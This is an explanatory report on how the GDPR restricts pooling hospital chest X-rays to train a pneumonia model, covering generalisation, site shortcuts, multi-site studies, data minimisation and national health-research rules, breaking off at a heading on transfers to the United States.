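# Data-protection law and pooled training data: the GDPR, model generalisation and federated learning

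## What do data-protection law and machine learning each require?

Data-protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. In Europe its main instrument is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules, and the examples are often information about people, such as medical images, loan histories and messages. The two fields conflict when a developer wants examples from many places. A model fitted to one hospital's records may do worse at another hospital, so the developer has a reason to copy records from several sources into one place and train there. Engineers call this pooling, or central training, and the GDPR restricts it at nearly every step.

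Many other countries have laws of this kind. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* covers the period from Sweden's law in 1973 to March 2025, with an average of 5.4 countries added each year since 2020. The GDPR is the most useful test case because it is strict and many legislatures have copied it. The think tank CEPA describes Sri Lanka's 2022 act as modelled directly on the GDPR, and notes that Brazil's drafters cited it and that the United Kingdom kept it in domestic law after leaving the European Union. Some copies are less complete. India's 2023 act, for instance, lacks rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation, two principles that matter a great deal for training sets. The United States has no general federal privacy law, only rules for particular sectors and states.

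The GDPR's text may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member governments had agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Their position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not finished by early December, and the existing wording remains the law until they do.

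### Three hospitals and a developer

Suppose a hospital in Germany holds 1,000 chest X-rays, one in France holds 3,000 and one in Spain holds 6,000. Each image comes with a radiologist's verdict on whether the patient had pneumonia. A developer in the United States wants to build a single model that reads X-rays for all three hospitals, which is an ordinary arrangement in medical AI. The obvious plan is for the hospitals to send their files to the developer, who would train the model on all 10,000 images on one server.

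### What counts as personal data, and who answers for it

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The word "identifiable" causes most of the difficulty. A file without a name in it can still be personal data if someone could identify the person directly or indirectly, for example from a patient number, a location or a physical feature. The test in Recital 26 (one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles) is whether the person could be identified by any means that the holder of the data, or anybody else, is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available.

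Suppose the Spanish hospital strips the names from its 6,000 images, gives each image a code, and keeps the list that matches codes to patients in a separate system. The images are now pseudonymised data, because nobody can tie them to a patient without that additional information. They are still personal data for the hospital, which has the list. It is harder to say whether they are also personal data for a developer who never gets the list, and much of the law on anonymisation depends on that question.

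The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to any identifiable person. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* calls data truly anonymised only if the process is irreversible, which sounds stricter than the recital's "reasonably likely" test. The recital is the better guide because it is part of the regulation, while the Commission's page is only a plain-language introduction. The GDPR also does not cover records of people who have died, though member states may make their own rules for them, so a large archive of old X-rays can contain files under two different sets of rules.

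"Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including storing, looking at, altering, combining, sending and erasing them. The Commission's list of examples includes shredding a document. Under the developer's plan, the German hospital processes data when it copies its 1,000 files, when it removes the names and when it sends the files. The developer processes data when it stores the files, trains on them and deletes them.

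Responsibility falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Two or more bodies that decide together are joint controllers. A processor acts on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. In the European Commission's example, a brewery hires a payroll firm. The brewery decides who gets paid and when, so it is the controller, and the payroll firm is the processor. A hospital that rents storage from a cloud company is likewise the controller. The American developer chooses what to build and wants the model as its own product, so it is probably a controller too, perhaps jointly with the hospitals. The hospitals remain responsible even if the server is in the United States, because the GDPR applies to the activities of an organisation established in the EU wherever the processing happens.

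### The principles, the legal basis and the extra rule for health data

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that every controller must follow. Some of them (fairness, transparency, accuracy, security) would apply to a pooled training set much as they apply to any database, but four others matter more when data is pooled for training.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation collects data for specified purposes and does not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* gives the example of a bank, which may use a client's records to see whether he qualifies for a better loan but may not pass them to insurance firms without his explicit consent. Patients had their X-rays taken for diagnosis, and training a commercial model on them is a different purpose. However, further use for scientific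 research, with proper safeguards, does not count as incompatible, so compatibility can depend largely on whether building a product is research.

Data minimisation means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The article sets no numerical limit. Recital 39 adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. Pooling is therefore harder to justify when another means exists. Federated learning, in which the records stay in the hospitals and only changes to the model are shared, may be one.

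Under storage limitation, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, though research data may be kept longer. The Commission's example of a breach is a recruitment office that plans to keep job-seekers' CVs for ten years. Model developers are similarly tempted to keep training sets, which are useful for retraining and for finding out why a model went wrong. Finally, accountability requires the controller to comply and to be able to prove it. For example, if a German regulator asks why 1,000 chest images left the country, the controller must have the reasons on file.

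Besides following the principles, a controller needs a legal basis for each use, and Article 6 lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- legitimate interest

Legitimate interest, the last of these, needs no consent, but the processing must be necessary for a legitimate aim, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that aim. Public authorities cannot rely on it when they carry out their official tasks, which may rule it out for a public hospital even where a private company could use it. Consent is only one of the six legal bases, so it is misleading, though common, to describe the GDPR as a law that makes companies win consumers' consent, as CEPA does when introducing its map.

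Health data need an Article 9 exception as well as an Article 6 basis. They belong to the special categories, along with data on ethnicity, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other matters, and Article 9 forbids anyone to process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. An X-ray qualifies as health data because recital 35 includes information derived from examining a part of the body. The exceptions most likely to help the developer are explicit consent, public interest in public health, and scientific research. The last two require a basis in EU or national law, and member states may add their own conditions for health data, so the German, French and Spanish hospitals may face different rules for the same project. Under recital 51, the general rules apply in addition to the special ones, so the hospitals that send the images and the developer that receives them must each satisfy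 both articles.

### Parameters, training and generalisation

The model the developer wants is a mathematical function that takes an X-ray, as a grid of pixel brightness values, and outputs a probability of pneumonia. It calculates this probability by combining the pixel values with other numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. The parameters determine the model's output for any given image, and training is the procedure that sets them.

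It works by repeated small corrections. The parameters start at random values, or at values left over from an earlier model. The computer runs a batch of images through the model and compares the outputs with the radiologists' verdicts. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into one number, which is large when the model is badly wrong. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing θ for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step, one correction is

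θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

and training consists of many thousands of these. On the pooled images, the loss is the average over all 10,000, which is the same as a weighted average over the hospitals:

L(θ) = 0.1 · L_Germany(θ) + 0.3 · L_France(θ) + 0.6 · L_Spain(θ)

The Spanish images therefore have six times as much influence on the parameters as the German ones, because there are six times as many of them.

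A low loss on the training images is easy to achieve and of little use by itself, because a model with millions of parameters can fit chance patterns in 10,000 images and even memorise some of the images. A hospital needs the model to generalise, meaning that it performs well on data it was not trained on, especially data from new places or new groups of patients.

Developers estimate this by holding data back. A developer with only the Spanish files might train on 4,800 of them and test on the remaining 1,200. This is an internal test, because the test images come from the same institution as the training images. A careful developer splits the files by patient, since having images of the same chest in both sets can inflate the result. An external test uses data from an institution that contributed nothing to training, such as the German hospital's 1,000 images. The internal test measures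 performance on more patients like those in the training set, with images taken on the same machines and judged by the same radiologists. Only the external test gives some idea of how the model performs elsewhere.

Once the developer has pooled data from all three hospitals, it has no external data left to test the model on. It must either find a fourth hospital or train three times, each time leaving out one hospital and testing on it.

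External results differ from internal ones because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The new hospital may have other scanners, older patients, or radiologists who use a different threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. A change in how common the disease is can alter the results by itself. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients wherever it is used. In an emergency department where 300 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 270 of them and 70 healthy people, so 79 per cent of the patients it flags are ill. In a clinic where only 50 in 1,000 have pneumonia, the same model flags 45 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 32 per cent of the patients it flags are ill. In practice, the two 90 per cent rates would probably change as well.

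### Where the two requirements collide

The natural remedy for distribution shift is to train on images from all the places where the model will be used. This is far easier if the images are on one server, where engineers can inspect the files, fix inconsistent labels, try a different model and retrain later. But each extra copy of a patient's X-ray is another place from which it can leak, and each new use takes it further from the reason the patient had it taken. The GDPR therefore requires a justification for every copy and every use, and an end date for storage. In *Development and Design of FLKit*, a guide for health researchers, Pirmani, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent tension in which the datasets most valuable for training generalisable models are also the most sensitive, the most regulated and the hardest to move.

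The conflict is sharper for some kinds of data than for others. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, distinguish collecting fewer records from collecting less information in each record. The developer could drop patients' addresses and replace exact ages with ranges, very likely without making the model worse. Leaving out the Spanish hospital's records, however, could harm it. According to the survey, privacy and performance conflict when pushed far enough, but careful minimisation often improves a model, and indiscriminate collection may add little.

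The legal test depends on such facts. Under Article 5, what is "necessary" is judged against the purpose, and a model meant for one ward in Spain needs less data than one meant for hospitals across Europe. A developer who claims the wider purpose has to show that images from more places make the model work better in new ones.

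## Does pooling data from more places make a model generalise better?

Pooling data from more places often makes a model generalise better, but the gain can be small, and a badly mixed training set can produce a worse model than one hospital's records would. The result depends largely on how many records the hospital that will use the model already has and on how the sources differ.

Most of the studies below measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC usually falls when a model is used at a new hospital. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, for example, the AUC of models that predicted deaths in intensive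 care fell by roughly 0.06 to 0.115 in external tests.

### How a model comes to recognise the hospital

Suppose the Spanish hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds and a fixed one for everybody else. Bedridden patients have pneumonia more often, and the portable images look a little different, with another contrast and perhaps a text marker in the corner. Early in training, gradient updates reinforce any feature that helps separate ill patients from healthy ones. The portable machine's look is easy to learn because it is the same in every image it takes, while pneumonia is a faint patch that varies from chest to chest. The model learns to detect the machine, and the loss falls. An internal test cannot reveal the problem because its images come from the same two machines. At a German hospital that X-rays everyone on a fixed machine, this clue doesn't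 help and the model does worse.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a real case of this inside Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Their network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent of patients) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

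Labelling practices can have a similar effect. Zech and colleagues got their Mount Sinai labels from software that read the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A model trained on those labels learns to count possible cases as positive.

Data from a second hospital can break the link between the portable machine and pneumonia. Suppose the French hospital uses its portable machine mainly for accident victims, few of whom have pneumonia. Relying on the look of the machine now raises the loss on the French images while lowering it on the Spanish ones, so the two sets of gradients pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Relying on a cloudy patch in the lung lowers the loss on both, so those gradients point the same way. Pooling breaks a misleading link only if the link varies between hospitals. Zech and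 colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model may learn to spot the tube instead of the collapse, and pooling would hardly help, because hospitals everywhere use the tubes.

### The 2018 pneumonia study

Zech and colleagues had 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai files by patient, trained the same type of network on each collection and on both together, and kept Indiana for the external test. These are the AUCs that Zech and colleagues report:

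| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model ranked the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images far better than the single-site models did, scoring 0.931. But it was no better at finding pneumonia at either site, since it scored slightly below the NIH model on NIH images alone and only matched the Mount Sinai model on Mount Sinai images alone.

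The explanation is that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. A small calculation shows how much a model can gain from such a difference. Suppose 300 of the German hospital's 1,000 images show pneumonia, and only 120 of the Spanish hospital's 6,000. Take a "model" that ignores the lungs and gives every German image a high score and every Spanish image a low one. It ranks an ill German above a healthy Spaniard correctly, gets an ill Spaniard and a healthy German the wrong way round, and ties whenever both patients come from the same hospital. If a tie counts as half, the AUC works out as

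AUC = ½ + ½ · (share of the ill who are German − share of the healthy who are German)

= ½ + ½ · (300/420 − 700/6,580) = 0.80

Within either hospital, this model does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If pneumonia were equally common in both, the two shares would be equal and the shortcut would not help. With Zech and colleagues' image counts, the formula gives an AUC of 0.86, and they measured 0.861 when they ranked their combined test set by hospital alone.

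A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. The same is true of newer collections. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network told four widely used public sets of chest X-rays apart almost perfectly, where guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

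To check that prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia. When both halves had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases were in the Mount Sinai half (9.9 per cent of its patients, against 0.1 per cent in the other half), the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer using only the internal test would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

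Zech and colleagues stress that their pooled model fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. But it still beat both single-site models there, as the last column of the table shows, and that would matter more to an Indiana hospital. This is weak evidence for pooling, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested for this danger on a larger scale in *When More is Less*. They used four public chest X-ray collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or any disease at all. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's, then tested both on new images from the two hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among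 four groups of test images (ill and healthy patients at each hospital).

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43 per cent. This test favoured pooling, since the model was also tested on the hospital that supplied the added data. Trimming the pooled set to the size of the single-hospital set raised the share of losses to 51 per cent, so part of the benefit in the other cases had come from having more images. In 37 of the 47 losses, accuracy rose for patients for whom a guess based on the hospital would be right and fell for the others, as expected if the model uses the hospital as a shortcut.

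The obvious remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. Compton and colleagues found that this improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then beat the single-hospital model. Where pooling had already helped, balancing made the model worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards images. Balancing also doesn't remove the image features that reveal which hospital a picture came from.

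Worst-group accuracy may make pooling look worse than it is. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the threshold for classifying a patient as ill, and a model trained on many more healthy chests will classify fewer patients as ill. Compton and colleagues found the largest losses where the added hospital had less disease. Moving the threshold might remove some of those losses.

That objection does not apply to every failure, because pooling can also lower the AUC at a place that contributed no data. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), networks trained to detect glaucoma on two collections of images and tested on a third had an AUC 0.048 lower than networks trained on the better of the two sources alone, with a margin of error from 0.003 to 0.092. A developer rarely knows in advance which source will be better. But on one of the collections, no network did better than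 guessing, including those trained on two sources.

### How much recent multi-site studies gained

A fair test of pooling compares a pooled model with a local one on the same patients, and too few studies do this. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four American medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work against an infection. Models trained only at Stanford performed worse at the other centres, and the worst drop they show, for vancomycin, was from 0.838 to 0.738. Their pooled models performed about equally well at all four centres. But they tested the Stanford and pooled models on different sets of patients, and they warn that the comparison cannot show how much pooling helped. They also had to leave vital signs out of the pooled data because one centre had no records of them.

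Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, did make the fair comparison, using 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems and twelve outcomes to predict. Their best models averaged 0.810 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.785 at the other two. Training on records from all three raised the average to 0.816, a gain of 0.006 over the models' scores at their own hospital. The type of model made a bigger difference. A standard method based on decision trees fell from 0.793 at its own hospital to 0.715 at the others, 0.070 below the best models there.

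Each of these hospitals had more than 15,000 stays to train on, so data from the others added little. When Burkhart and colleagues trained local models on fewer stays, a model built from the other two hospitals' records did better until the local model had about 3,000 stays, though this number varied somewhat between hospitals.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measured the value of outside data in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. For each database in turn, they trained a model on others and then worked out how many local patients a purely local model would need to match it. For five of the six main databases, it needed between about 1,500 and 15,000, depending on the task. Once a hospital had somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000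 patients of its own, the outside data no longer helped. Between those two points, adjusting the outside model with local records worked best.

Outside data also help less when the patients differ from the hospital's own. For a Chinese children's hospital, the outside data were worth only about 100 local patients on two of the four tasks, since the training records came mostly from adults. Outside records are worth less, one for one, than a hospital's own. Londschien and colleagues cite a rule that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. The rule comes from *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, a project that trained on 650,000 stays from three continents.

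Results from other kinds of medical data are mixed. In *ActiTect*, which screens for a sleep disorder using movement sensors, a model trained on data from several centres had about the same AUC at outside centres as a single-centre model, and slightly lower accuracy by another measure. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* tested 41 centrally trained brain-tumour models at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most institutions, but even the top-ranked one failed on some patients, including some at institutions that had supplied training data. A review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, links multicentre training to smaller drops in performance at new hospitals. But that evidence comes from a handful of studies, and a small drop does not show how well a single-centre version would have done.

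The largest gain came from pooling images without their diagnoses. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers first trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from two collections to learn the general appearance of chests, then trained it to recognise pneumonia using one labelled source. Multi-site pretraining raised the AUC by about 0.095 on a collection left out of the pretraining. Part of the reason may be that a network pretrained without diagnoses cannot learn at that stage that one hospital has more pneumonia than another. Forcing the network to discard information about which site an image came from helped in some cases but not others.

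### Variety of sources against number of records

A pooled model may do better because its data are more varied or simply because there are more of them. *REVELIO* (2025) separated the two effects for models that estimate a person's mental workload from body signals and eye movements, during tasks that included a memory test, a cooking video game and driving. It first cut the multi-source training set to the size of a single source, then restored the rest of the data. Restoring the data raised the AUC by 0.004 on average, and the gain was not statistically significant in any of the twelve comparisons. The benefit of variety was uneven, and depended on whether driving was among the training tasks or was the new task.

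*DIVE* (2026) covers a more distant field, the training of AI agents to use software tools. Spreading 12,000 examples over four subject areas instead of one improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. Increasing the number to 48,000 within one area mostly improved performance on tasks the agents already knew. The examples were synthetic, so the result applies to medical records only by analogy.

Theory also supports this. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a rule in which the number of records needed from each source is inversely proportional to the number of sources, so doubling the number of hospitals halves what each must contribute and leaves the total unchanged. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), experiments with photographs, drawings and handwritten digits mostly show that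 more sources shrink the gap between training error and error on a new source. A smaller gap does not always mean a smaller error on the new source, because the gap also shrinks when the model does worse on its training data.

Variety seems to matter more than volume when the developer already has a few thousand records from one place and wants the model to work somewhere noticeably different, because more records from the first place add little new information. Volume matters more when the disease is rare. A sample of 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 2 per cent of patients have pneumonia contains only about 20 cases, and mixing hospitals does not make up for having too few ill patients. Generated images cannot yet fully replace real ones. *RoentMod* (2025) added artificially altered X-rays to the NIH collection and reduced the model's use of shortcuts, but models trained on much larger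 collections still did better on outside data.

The thresholds from intensive care are only a rough guide for the three hospitals, since X-rays are a different kind of data. They suggest that the German hospital, with 1,000 images, has the most to gain from a shared model, and that the Spanish hospital, with 6,000, may gain little for its own patients. The developer could begin with 1,000 images from each hospital, compare their rates of pneumonia, and add more images in steps, testing each time on a hospital left out of training. If the score stops rising at 5,000 images, the developer will find it hard to justify the other 5,000 as necessary under the data-minimisation principle.

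## Where does the GDPR stand in the way of a central training set?

Under the GDPR, the three hospitals could lawfully pool all 10,000 X-rays on one server, but only after meeting a series of conditions. Some of these depend on national law or on how a regulator weighs the facts.

Much of the current interpretation of these conditions comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data-protection authorities agree on common guidance. The EDPB published its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) as a draft in April. The public consultation ended on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

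### Reusing X-rays taken for treatment

Training a model is a new purpose for X-rays taken to treat patients, and Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether it is compatible with the original one. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, summarises them for developers in *AI system development* (2026): the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

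For the X-rays, these factors conflict, and careful lawyers could easily disagree about the outcome. Detecting pneumonia is close to the original purpose, and the hospitals can replace names with codes. But the patients dealt with a doctor in confidence, the data concern their health, and a foreign company would sell the result. If the project fails the test, the hospitals need the patients' consent or a law that authorises the reuse.

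Scientific research skips this test, because Article 5(1)(b) presumes that it is compatible. The EDPB applies the presumption to both sides of a handover, so neither the hospital that provides the images nor the developer that receives them for its own research has to assess compatibility. To decide whether a project is research, the EDPB looks for six things:

- a methodical plan
- adherence to ethical standards
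- verifiable results that the researchers share
- independent and qualified researchers
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to produce new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way

If a project has all six, the people running it can presume that it is research. Otherwise, they have to justify the claim. For-profit projects can also qualify. One of the EDPB's examples is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, goes through ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify.

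The American developer falls between the two. Building a pneumonia model, testing it at an outside hospital and publishing the results, including the failures, looks like research, but retraining a finished product every few months to keep customers happy does not. Finck and Biega (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that many companies do not separate research from product development. At Google, for example, research scientists work inside engineering teams and many of them develop products. If the exemption covers only separate research teams, they warn, companies will have a reason to split up teams that work better together.

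The presumption also covers only further use for research, so if the developer obtains the images for research and later wants to use them for something else, it must do the compatibility test.

The presumption for research also covers statistics, and training resembles statistics because it turns many records into one set of parameters. Finck and Biega think training a general model might qualify. But recital 162 excludes results that support decisions about particular people, and a model that reads X-rays is built to support such decisions, so relying on the presumption here would be risky.

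A well-prepared project would write a research plan and fix a narrow purpose before moving any data. CNIL does not accept "the development and improvement of an AI system" as a purpose because it is too broad. "A model that flags possible pneumonia on adult chest X-rays in European hospitals" would be far better, and would also help the developer decide later how many images it needs.

### The legal basis and the exception for health data

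Each controller also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Recital 50 suggests that compatible reuse needs no new one, but the EDPB wants the controller to check that the original basis suits the new use. A public hospital that relies on a task in the public interest to treat patients can often rely on that basis again. Consent or a legal obligation usually does not cover the new use. The American developer cannot rely on a public task under American law, because the task must come from EU or member-state law. It would more likely rely on legitimate interest, where the EDPB gives research significant weight.

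The Article 9 ban on using health data is the harder obstacle, and legitimate interest does not lift it. The project needs either the patients' explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

Consent can be fairly broad. The EDPB accepts consent to an area of research, such as oncology, when the individual projects are not yet known, though "scientific research" alone is too vague. The EDPB describes a network of university hospitals that asks patients to consent to research in listed medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews every project, and each one is announced on a website. After five years, the hospitals must ask returning patients for consent again before adding new records. A hospital may not make treatment conditional on consent to unrelated research. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital must delete or anonymise the data unless it has another basis for keeping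 them.

Asking for consent works well for future patients but badly for an archive. The German hospital would have to trace 1,000 people, some of whom have moved or are too ill to answer. If only 600 agree, the developer loses 400 images, and probably not at random, since the sickest patients may be the least likely to reply. A model trained on few severe cases could perform worse for those patients.

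### Three countries, three sets of conditions

The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) does not require consent, but its terms depend largely on national law, including any extra conditions a country has set under Article 9(4). The EDPB lists Section 27(1) of the German Federal Data Protection Act and Article 44-6 of the French Data Protection Act among the laws meant to provide the exception, but says it has not reviewed them.

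German law allows research on health data without consent if the researcher's interest considerably outweighs the patient's, so each project has to argue that it does. In France, a health-research project must generally either follow a standard procedure published by the data-protection authority, CNIL, or obtain CNIL's authorisation. Spain's data-protection act of 2018 allows health research on pseudonymised data if the people who replace the names work separately from the researchers.

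The project could meet all three sets of conditions, but it would need legal advice in each country. The strictest rule would tend to shape the design for everyone, because the developer wants a single training set. Recital 53 cautions that national conditions should not hamper the flow of data across borders within the EU, but it doesn't specify which form the French hospital must file. If one country's approval fails or arrives late, the training set will have fewer images and none from that country.

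### Safeguards and telling the patients

Article 89 requires safeguards for research. The EDPB prefers anonymous data if they serve the purpose, then pseudonymised data, and allows names only where strictly necessary. A pneumonia model does not need names, but the developer needs a code for each patient to keep the training and test sets separate. The hospitals would therefore send pseudonymised images under a contract that forbids re-identification and further reuse. CNIL recommends such an agreement between the original holder and the new user. The EDPB also wants repeated checks that pseudonymisation still protects people, since combining datasets can make re-identification easier.

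Under Article 13(3), an organisation that collected data directly from people must inform them of a new purpose before using the data for that purpose. Article 13 has no exception for disproportionate effort, so the hospitals may have to contact 10,000 patients even when they don't need anyone's consent. The developer receives the images indirectly, so it can use the exception in Article 14(5) if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

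### How much data is "necessary"?

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but a few thousand more images usually make a model slightly better. It is therefore unclear whether "necessary" means necessary for a model that works or for the best model the developer could build.

In their 2025 survey of data minimisation in machine learning, Staab and colleagues interpret necessary data as the smallest set of features or records that reaches an acceptable level of performance. They add that any data beyond that must bring a meaningful gain. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the purpose as training a model with optimal performance, so minimisation means removing the records that contribute nothing.

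Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose a rule in between. They track how performance changes as the dataset grows. It is poor at first, then improves steadily, then flattens out. Writing σ for performance, n for the amount of data and t for a threshold chosen in advance, a developer should stop collecting once

dσ/dn ≤ t

or, in words, once the next batch of data improves the model by too little to matter.

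The choice of reading makes a large practical difference. Suppose the developer trains on growing samples from the three hospitals and tests each version at a fourth, with these invented results:

| Training images | AUC at the fourth hospital | Gain from the last 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.780 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.820 | 0.040 |
| 6,000 | 0.840 | 0.020 |
| 8,000 | 0.845 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.847 | 0.002 |

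If the doctors are satisfied with any AUC above 0.80, 4,000 images are enough. A developer that stops when another 2,000 images would add less than 0.01 to the AUC needs 6,000. One that wants the best model needs all 10,000. The strictest and loosest readings differ by 6,000 people's X-rays and 0.027 of AUC. Real gains can be even smaller, as in the intensive-care study by Burkhart and colleagues.

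The best-model reading has some support in medicine and in case law. A slightly weaker model will miss some pneumonia cases that a better one would catch. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice considered legitimate interest and asked whether the company could achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. A model that misses more patients is arguably not just as effective. But this reading sets almost no limit, because nearly any extra record might improve the score slightly, and the developer chooses which score to use.

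Finck and Biega describe two ways in which tying data minimisation to performance could reward the wrong behaviour. A developer has to predict whether more data will help before collecting them, so one with an over-optimistic prediction would seem entitled to collect more. A developer could also choose a data-hungry type of model and then say that it needs the data. Over-optimism is a real risk, because Shanmugam and colleagues found that many common ways of extrapolating the curve systematically overestimate the value of additional data. They used recommendation data, such as film ratings, so the size of the error may be different for medical images.

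CNIL takes a middle position. It allows very large training sets, but tells developers to choose the technique that achieves the desired result, or one "of the same order", with the least personal data, and not to use deep learning by default. In the invented example, 0.840 is surely of the same order as 0.847, and 0.820 may or may not be. No regulator has fixed a number, and *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) still lists the lack of widely accepted technical definitions as an obstacle to minimisation.

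Article 5 also requires data to be adequate, which can justify using more. Finck and Biega give the example of groups under-represented in a training set, for whom a model may be inaccurate until the developer adds more of their records. The 1,000 German images might barely change the average score but still be necessary if the model would otherwise fail German patients. This argument is much stronger for images from a new place than for another 2,000 from Spain.

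A developer can add images in steps, plot how the model's performance changes, and document the result. But even the first step uses personal data unless synthetic or anonymous images are adequate, so the developer cannot fully establish how many images it needs before it starts processing personal data.

### Storage limits and the impact assessment

A developer cannot keep the images after training just because they might be useful later. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that minimisation already rules out collecting as much data as possible for that reason. The EDPB accepts storage for checking research results, for example during peer review, and for future projects in a specified area of research that the controller can reasonably foresee. It does not accept storage for "research" in general. The hospitals could allow the developer to keep coded images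 until it has validated and published the model, then require it to justify keeping each category of data longer.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, including large-scale use of health data. The GDPR does not define "large-scale", but a project with 10,000 patients in three countries would probably qualify. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to patients and set out measures against them. Pooling involves several of the risk factors that the EDPB tells researchers to look for, including the volume of data, the combination of datasets and the sharing of records with partners.

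The assessment doesn't need a regulator's approval. But if a high risk remains despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data-protection authority before processing the data. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, can take six more for a complex case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. For a project with hospitals in three countries, this could mean a delay of several months. Hospitals that plan strong safeguards from the start may avoid the consultation.

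### Sending the images to the United States

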